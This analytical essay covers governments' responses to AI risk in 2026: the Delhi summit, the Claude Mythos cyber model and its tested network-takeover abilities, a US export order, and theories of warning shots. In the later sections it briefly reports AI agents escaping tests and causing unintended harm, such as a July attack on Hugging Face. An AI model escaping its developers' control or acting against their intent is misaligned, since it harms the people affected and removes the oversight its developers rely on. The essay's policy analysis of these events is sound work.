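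- The winners of the AI race will be those who spread small, cheaper models through their economies fastest.
- Small models are rapidly catching up with the largest ones.
- Progress at the frontier is beginning to level off.

Ball and Leicht argued in a report for an American think tank that governments should plan for superintelligence, and they brought the report to Delhi. Ball is optimistic that they changed some minds, but not many.

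Both men are reporting conversations, and neither counted how many officials held which view. Both also strongly believe that superintelligence is coming, so they may mistake ordinary caution for denial. But Jagdeo, who knows small developing countries better, told the plenary that policymakers in those countries often don't know what AI could do for them, and that some technical staff resist it because they fear becoming obsolete. Segerie estimates that a third of the policymakers he meets have not heard of the danger, which also suggests that ignorance remains common. The doubters Ball describes are probably the officials who specialise in AI and travel to summits.

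### Which doubts were reasonable

Leicht says officials would mostly explain their doubts by pointing to money. TIME reports that in Delhi, Sam Altman of OpenAI said early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI could arrive within five years. Both men's companies were looking for customers. Jagdeo complained of "carpetbagging" companies that sell AI to unsuspecting officials. His government had just bought a model to read medical scans, and he asked how he could know whether it was the best on the market. Officials who cannot check what companies say about such a product have good reason to be wary of what similar companies say about superintelligence.

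But the companies' interest in selling AI was a reason to seek a second opinion, and one was available in Delhi, where Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report on behalf of a panel of international experts. The companies' vast spending is also some evidence that they believe their own forecasts, although sincere investors can be wrong. Britain later showed how useful an independent source can be when Burnham turned to his government's AI Security Institute, but most governments have no such institute.

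Ball puts more weight on a second reason, that officials hear AGI as an American, even imperialist, idea. The American delegation did little to correct this impression. Before the summit, Tech Policy Press' *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on Domination* (2026) predicted that the delegation would promote American chips, networks and models, and Kratsios did offer all three as a package. Some critics thought the hosts were helping the Americans. Deshmukh and Samdub (2026), in *Beyond Impact Lingo*, argued that phrases such as "AI for Good" were being used to justify a "machine god" future that thrives on "modern imperialism". They thought the summit made the path to superintelligence sound friendly, whereas Ball thought it ignored superintelligence.

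Ball objects that disliking the people who make a forecast does not make it wrong. That is true, but officials also had to decide how far to rely on American suppliers, and a supplier's nationality matters a great deal to that decision. Washington's order in June cutting foreigners off from Fable justified the fear of dependence and showed that the US government thought frontier models valuable enough to withhold. Officials who talked of independence did not always act on it. Harvard's Ash Center notes that India joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group, despite its talk of sovereignty.

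The officials who expected AI progress to level off were wrong, and their belief had the least support even in February. Brookings reports that specialists in several Delhi sessions described how hard it had become to test new models, because the models were becoming too capable for the existing tests. Cheap models could soon do what expensive ones had done some months before, but a small model that stays a few months behind is not catching up if the most advanced models keep improving. Within weeks Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and Narayan's September statement to the British Parliament showed that AI's cyber abilities were still growing fast.

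The last reason, that local use matters more, is mainly about priorities. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's information technology ministry, gave it in the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* (2026). He accepted that frontier risks and the competition for computing power matter, but thought making AI useful and inclusive was more urgent for most countries. Someone can believe this and also expect AGI within five years, so the view concerns salience as much as belief. Nothing since February has shown that India was wrong to want AI in clinics and schools, but a country that uses only small local models can still suffer a cyberattack by someone using a frontier model.

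Ball also suggests that the doubt is a form of denial, the first stage of grief, because superintelligence could upend a country's plans and way of life. This may be true of some people, but it is hard to test, because someone who was unconvinced after weighing the evidence would say much the same things in a meeting.

### The mistakes that Leicht expects

Leicht thinks governments that underestimate AI will make at least one of four mistakes:

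- They will weaken their economies by favouring, or even requiring, domestic or open-source AI that is worse than the best foreign models.
- They will spend years trying to build a frontier model of their own and lose the chance to secure imports.
- They will sell companies, factories or datasets that the AI industry depends on for much less than they will be worth.
- They will be unprepared when AI reduces jobs and tax revenue.

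The first two are mistakes only if frontier models turn out to be essential, which Leicht openly assumes. Calling the third a mistake requires much less belief in AI's importance. Suppose a foreign buyer offers a government €10 billion for a chip-equipment company that will be worth €8 billion if AI changes little and €100 billion if AI transforms the economy. If *p* is the chance of transformation, the company's expected value is 8 + 92*p* billion euros, which exceeds the offer if *p* is above about 2%. A minister who thinks Altman is almost certainly wrong should still refuse to sell, unless the government badly needs the money now.

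Ball makes a similar point without the arithmetic. He says governments do not have to admit that the American technologists were right, but they need strategies that would still work if they were. Doubtful officials may find this easier to accept than the claim that superintelligence is coming.

Leicht considers three ways to respond to the gap. One is to accept that governments will act only after the shock, and prepare to limit the damage. He thinks this is a gamble, because the later governments take AI seriously, the worse the shock will be. Another is to export American AI to allies on terms that benefit both sides. That will achieve little while buyers see Americans as exploitative salesmen, but it could spread if a few trusted countries tried it and were pleased with the results.

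He therefore puts most of his hope in the third, a renewed effort to engage with governments and raise awareness. He admits he has written too much about middle powers in general, and says "essays will no longer do". He wants detailed work on the policies of a few influential countries, and suggests starting with South Korea, Japan and Canada. The people who do this work should probably be independent of American companies, as Segerie argues and the experiment with the caucus staffer and the campaigner suggests.

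### Electricity, data and skills

The Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments on technology, thinks many poorer states face a different problem. It says they are held back mainly by weak data systems, unreliable power, too little computing capacity and institutions that were not designed for digital services. About a third of the world's people are offline. Europe and North America have 17% of the world's population and about 60% of its servers, or roughly seven times as many servers per person as the rest of the world.

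The institute warns such governments against starting trial projects they cannot expand, regulating technologies nobody there uses yet, and publishing AI strategies with no link to a budget. Speakers in Delhi described the same difficulties. Lula cited an estimate that 660 million people will still have no electricity in 2030. Botswana's minister said a policy alone would not be enough, and that his country was still collecting and sorting the data AI systems would need. Jagdeo said governments readily spend $20 million on a road but would not see the value in spending the same on AI, even if it did more for health and education. That last problem is partly one of belief about what today's AI can do for a clinic, rather than about superintelligence.

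The institute is probably right that capacity limits the use of AI in public services. A health minister who becomes convinced that AGI is near still cannot run a diagnostic system in a hospital without reliable power. Capacity explains much less about the summit's silence on frontier risk. France, Germany and Finland have electricity, data and engineers, and they endorsed the same declaration as Botswana. A poor state also needs very little capacity to call for a treaty or vote for one at the United Nations.

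Public opinion gives politicians in many of these countries another reason to focus on the use of AI. The institute cites surveys in which 78% of Indonesians and 73% of Mexicans said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 37% of Americans. It adds that optimism tends to be higher where people know less about AI. Few of these voters are worried about extinction, the risk a president would be warning them about.

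### What organisations told the United Nations

The 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance give a wider view than two men's conversations in Delhi, although most of the evidence they provide is about organisations rather than governments. The search by meaning that corrected Segerie's word count found loss of control, or something close to it, in 108 submissions (7%). It also flagged submissions that mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. Segerie looked at the submissions it flagged and found that only about ten discussed extinction, the permanent loss of human power or uncontrollable superintelligence, hence his figure of under 1%.

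Loss of control was therefore a known but minority concern. The gap between 7% and under 1% may reflect real disagreement about how bad losing control would be, as well as the caution about naming risks that Segerie describes.

More than 200 submissions called for "red lines", meaning things nobody should build AI to do or let it do. Only 108 mentioned loss of control, so at least about 90 organisations wanted firm limits on AI without mentioning that danger, which suggests that people can want some of the same rules for different reasons.

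### Policy without shared belief

Whittlestone starts from that possibility in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, a 2025 essay in Transformer. She accepts that advocates should try to make governments care more, and should have proposals ready for when interest rises. But she also suggests treating governments' level of interest as fixed and looking for measures that reduce the risks from AI while serving goals officials already have. Using AI to develop vaccines appeals to ministers who want growth, and could protect people from a virus designed with AI. A government team that tests new models can spot commercial opportunities as well as dangers. Preparing for a cyberattack on the power grid makes sense whatever a minister thinks of superintelligence. Whittlestone insists that such measures must really serve the officials' goals, and that advocates should not disguise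 a safety policy as something else.

Delhi offers some support for this, because several measures discussed there don't require anyone to agree about AGI. Teo wanted better testing tools within a year, so that companies could give practical assurances about their models. Cormann reported that 25 organisations in nine countries had already described how they manage AI risks under a voluntary code that the G7 began in Hiroshima, and he wanted them to start sharing information about failures and near misses. Even the promise to test models in more languages could help, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Swahili.

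Leicht rejects the general idea that governments can make enough progress on "low-hanging fruit" while agreeing only vaguely that AI is important, though he does not name Whittlestone. He thinks a government needs a minimum of awareness to know which assets to keep, which imports to secure and how much to pay for them.

Whittlestone and Leicht are mostly discussing different policies. Whittlestone is looking for ways to reduce danger, while Leicht wants countries to secure a share of AI's benefits. An official can prepare hospitals for cyberattacks without an opinion on what a chip-equipment company will be worth in 2031. But Whittlestone's approach works only for measures that are cheap or have other benefits. Stopping the release of a profitable model because it might escape human control has no such benefit, so a government would have to believe in the danger before it accepted the cost.

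## Claude Mythos in 2026: what governments learned from a model's release

After the Delhi summit in February 2026, Anton Leicht concluded that only AI's real effects, such as accidents or job losses, would change officials' minds. A partial test came on 7 April, when Anthropic announced a model so good at breaking into computers that it would not release it to the public. Within ten days, the model dominated discussion among finance ministers and central bankers. No briefing campaign had won so much attention from such senior people so quickly. But most of their governments responded by protecting banks and asking for access to the model. Few said much about losing control of AI until AI agents escaped from tests that summer.

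### What Anthropic announced

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

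An attacker can use such a model as easily as a defender. Anthropic therefore gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before anyone exploited them. Anthropic did not plan a general release, and said it first needed safeguards that could block a model's most dangerous outputs. It also expected others to have similar models soon.

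Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* quotes Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, as saying that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement mentions discussions with American officials but no such agreement.

Britain's government tested the model. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it in a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.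 However, the network had no staff defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would get into a well-defended system.

### Why finance ministries reacted first

Many of the first officials to respond oversaw banks, not AI. The table shows what five governments did in April. It draws on Bloomberg, Lord's *World must grapple with AI risks* (2026), Jiji Press' *Japan to Set up Panel to Address Risks from Claude Mythos* (2026), RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* and Kendall and Jarvis's *AI cyber threats* (2026), an open letter from two British ministers.

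| Government | Who acted | What they did | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Treasury and Federal Reserve | Summoned the heads of large banks | Defensive |
| Canada | Bank of Canada; AI minister | Met banks; met Anthropic | Defensive, and a request for access |
| Japan | Financial Services Agency, with the Bank of Japan | Planned a working group with the financial industry | Defensive, and a request for access |
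| European Union | European Commission | Held talks with Anthropic and pointed to its duties under the code of practice | An existing safety rule, and a request for access |
| Britain | Technology and security ministers; Bank of England | Wrote to business leaders; met banks and insurers | Defensive |

The International Monetary Fund and World Bank were holding their spring meetings in Washington that month. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that until about a week before the meetings, most policymakers had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt. Instead, Mythos dominated their discussions, a large rise in salience over about ten days. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called Mythos "a very serious challenge for all of us".

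These officials already thought that a cyberattack could bring down a bank, and it was their job to prevent one. Their regular meetings also showed them that others were worried. Japan's finance minister said on 22 April that American and European officials had already discussed the problem, and that Greece's finance minister had raised it with her directly (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026). Two days later she met the governor of the Bank of Japan, the head of the stock exchange and the heads of the three largest banks, and they approved the working group. By comparison, ControlAI needed about 16 months to collect 125 signatures from British politicians, most of whom had no say over policy.

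Some of these officials considered rules as well as defences. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said there was no framework for governing such models and "we need to work on that". Bailey wondered when to write the rules, because acting too early could miss the target and acting too late could let things get out of control.

Regulators also lacked information. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey reported by Global News, only 24% of financial authorities collected data on how the firms they supervise use AI. Two in ten described their own use of AI as advanced, less than half the rate among firms. A central bank could take Mythos very seriously and still not know which of the banks it supervised were most exposed.

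Britain had less need to ask for access, because its institute had already tested the model, and its ministers concentrated on defence. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, asked AI companies to help build systems that find and fix weaknesses in critical networks, according to a UK government press release. The communications regulator Ofcom wrote to companies that run essential services. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that a group convened by the Bank of England declared the financial industry "prepared" within about two weeks of the announcement. None of these steps put a new duty on the companies that build such models.

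### The EU's wait for access

The European Commission had a law on frontier AI but could not enforce it against developers until August, so in April it could only remind Anthropic that the company had signed the code of practice. Some European regulators complained that they had been kept uninformed, since most of them had not been able to test the model. Anthropic then turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesman promised to get access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's powers took effect.

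At the end of May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access in person (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). A few days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would give ENISA access, though the two sides still had to agree on terms for secure access, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Eight weeks after the announcement, the EU was still negotiating over a model that JPMorgan Chase had been using since April. The Commission plainly thought the model mattered, but it had little leverage over the company until August.

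### The American order of 12 June

In early June Anthropic released two stronger models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against hacking. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

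Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the reason for the directive. The company understood that officials had heard of a way round Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed the method and found that it exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if the government treated every developer this way. It thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open process set out in law.

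The Commerce Department let selected partners use the models again, then withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic restored access worldwide the next day. Bove calls this a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, as Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

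This was the most forceful action any government took about a frontier model in 2026. Officials were worried about hackers, had a long-standing power to control exports, and were dealing with a company in the United States, so they needed neither a new law nor a belief in superintelligence to act.

### What other governments learned from the order

*Carney's Middle Powers Race to Thwart US-China Dominance of AI* (Crawford, Van Oosterom et al., 2026), a survey by Bloomberg's reporters, shows what governments were planning just before the order. It was published earlier the same day and draws on official replies, interviews and public documents from three continents. Many governments feared being sidelined by the United States and China. South Korea had more than tripled its AI budget for 2026, to 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion). The Netherlands was working on an "AI Delta Plan", named after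 its programme of flood defences, and Estonia feared that its language would die out online unless the country adopted AI quickly. Many leaders worried most about jobs. None of the officials quoted mentions losing control of AI.

Several of these programmes were under way before April, so Mythos did not cause them, but the June order gave their supporters a much better argument. On 16 June the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that civil servants would get an AI tool based on models from the French company Mistral. Bergen and Nussbaum, in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, quote him as saying, "We cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners". He added that a French company would replace the American firm Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency, though Palantir said its contract there remained in force.

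The order was a main topic at that week's G7 summit in Evian. President Macron said that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, and Narendra Modi asked for broad access to American AI. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain requested an exemption and Washington refused. The AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, so even close cooperation with American developers had not protected British users' access. This weakens the argument British ministers were still making in December, that avoiding legislation keeps access safe.

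By then, Anthropic had let 200 institutions in 15 countries test Mythos Preview, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Those institutions now had reason to wonder how long such access would last. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* compares the embargo with the American response to Edward Snowden's leaks about surveillance, because both times Washington treated allies as adversaries and so encouraged them to treat the United States the same way.

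Governments found it hard to keep their promises to buy less from America. In late June, less than three weeks after the order, the EU joined the American-led supply-chain group Pax Silica, which France had at first opposed. Japan's Noetra project, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested, is developing Japanese models for robots and factories, but Brookings points out that it plans to train them on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia.

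### The dispute over hype

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who was meeting ministers' staff in Europe during these months, reports that Mythos made them worry more about cyberattacks but not about other AI risks. They also remained suspicious of Anthropic. At every meeting, he had to concede that the company was good at marketing and that people had somewhat exaggerated what the model could do, before insisting that the trend was real. He admits that his own think tank was too slow to take full advantage of the opportunity. He also accepts that Mythos may have done more for political awareness of cyber risk than every civil-society organisation combined.

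Officials who suspected hype could find some support. By 1 June, the early fears about attacks appeared "overstated", according to Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* (2026). Ofcom warned of "a clear escalation", but told companies that the AI Security Institute had found the model only "incrementally more capable" of exploiting flaws than earlier ones.

Two months without disasters did not show that the danger had been small. Anthropic had kept the model from the public and given defenders a head start, so the precautions may have worked. The institute's own staff ran the tests and published their limits, so its results were not marketing. An official who wondered whether Mythos was hype could have learned within weeks that it was a real advance, though nobody yet knew how it would perform against good defences.

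Others saw more change than Segerie did. The Irish Times reports that some officials in Washington were alarmed that Mythos could decide for itself how to approach a problem, and worried that nobody regulated the companies. Eli Crane raised a graver fear at that month's House roundtable. The G7 leaders put AI high on their agenda in June, but their draft statement promised further discussion of AI's risks "notably in the financial sector", which is close to what Segerie describes. Presidents and prime ministers were now paying attention to AI, but mostly to how hackers could use it.

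The exclusive period was also short. By October Anthropic was inviting qualified security professionals to apply for a newer version of Mythos.

### The agents that escaped in the summer

Governments feared what people might do with Mythos. In the summer's incidents, such as the July attack on Hugging Face, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) did harmful things their developers had not intended.

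These incidents led more politicians to talk about control. Then came the bills in Congress, Britain's incident-response team and cabinet committee, and the European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. But the strongest responses took two to five months, compared with ten days for Mythos. One likely reason is that every finance ministry already had people responsible for the risk of attacks on banks, while hardly any government had a minister or team responsible for escaped agents.

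National leaders also reacted differently that autumn. Andy Burnham repeated the warnings that Trump had called a hoax. Burnham had advice from his government's own experts, but that cannot explain the whole difference, because Trump also had an industry to protect and a race with China to win.

### Elmore's three conditions

In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, offers a theory of why some alarming events persuade people and others do not. Elmore argues that a disaster usually leads to confusion. For example, if an AI system running hospital equipment killed several thousand intensive care patients, hospitals would first blame power cuts or a faulty update, and most people would have moved on by the time investigators found the cause.

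On this theory, an event works as a warning shot only if people already think such an event would show that AI is dangerous, they quickly recognise that it has happened, and it points to an obvious next step. ChatGPT met all three conditions for Elmore, who had thought for years about what it would mean if a computer could hold a conversation. Months later, Elmore left a job in another field to found the group.

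On cyber risk, Mythos met the conditions. Central bankers already knew that a tool for finding flaws in every major operating system would be dangerous, they could grasp the news in a sentence, and they knew to call the banks and fix the software. On loss of control, it failed the first condition. Most officials had never thought about what an early sign of it would look like, so they saw a model that broke into networks by itself as a better hacking tool. They also had no obvious next step beyond better security.

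The American order in June also met the conditions, but the danger it confirmed was dependence on American technology. European politicians had talked for years about a "kill switch" in Washington, and the researcher Mathilde Velliet told Bloomberg that the order "materialises a risk that had been on everyone’s mind". Politicians understood the risk at once, and the next step was to buy European. France acted within four days. Risto Uuk used the same week to argue for common rules on releasing models, telling DW that safety could not depend on one company's goodwill, but far more politicians talked about sovereignty than about such rules.

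The summer's incidents came closest to meeting the conditions for loss of control. They were easy to describe, and by then more politicians had heard the argument that AI might act against its makers' wishes. People still disagreed about what to do next, with proposals ranging from better test procedures to a ban on superintelligence.

Elmore's first condition makes the theory hard to disprove, since anyone can explain a failed warning by saying that people were not ready for it. The theory is more useful for making predictions in advance. For example, it implies that politicians who had been briefed on loss of control should have reacted more strongly to the July incidents than those who had not. Researchers could check this using ControlAI's records of whom it met and when.

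*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more pessimistic view of warnings. It cites a study in which people sceptical of AI risk considered a series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They predicted that this would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%. But people may be bad at predicting their own reactions. In March 2026, for example, few central bankers would have guessed that they would spend the spring meetings discussing Claude Mythos.

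The other claim is that a weak early alarm makes people ignore later ones. *The Lemoine Effect*, from If Anyone Builds It, names this after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule in 2022 for claiming that a chatbot was sentient. If the effect were strong, governments that had come to think the Mythos scare overblown should have dismissed the summer's incidents. Some people probably did, but officials in London and Brussels took the later events more seriously, so the first alarm does not seem to have made them less attentive.

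### Whether safety rules wait for accidents

The history of safety rules in other industries is more mixed than people who expect a warning shot to settle the matter often suggest. They say the rules came mostly after disasters, and Segerie concedes much of this, citing aviation's string of crashes and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

American aviation got safety rules early, in 1926, when Congress gave the Commerce Department power to license pilots and certify aircraft. Fatal crashes were common by then, but the industry asked for the law because it thought passengers would not trust aeroplanes without one. Later accidents made the rules stricter. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, and two years later Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration.

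Nuclear power fits the claim less well. The United States required licences for private reactors from 1954, three years before its first full-scale nuclear power station opened, and its Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work four years before the Three Mile Island accident. After that accident, the commission imposed stricter rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans. Britain fits better, because its 1959 licensing law followed a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. Early nuclear regulators also had an advantage that AI regulators lack, because Hiroshima had shown people, before any reactor accident, that the technology could kill on a huge scale.

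A shock can also bring quick legislation without hurting anyone. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and less than a year later Congress passed a law that put large sums into education. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled, according to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*. Americans already knew that Soviet science was advancing, and the launch made them see what this meant. They responded by competing harder, much as France did in June 2026, so a shock of this kind can speed up a race as easily as it can produce safety rules.

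In both American industries, accidents led to stricter rules partly because a regulator already existed and could write or propose them. AI followed the same pattern in 2026. The European Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic about the escaped agents under threat of a fine because the EU had passed its law two years earlier. British ministers had promised a law in 2024 but had not delivered it, so they had to rely on what the companies chose to tell them.
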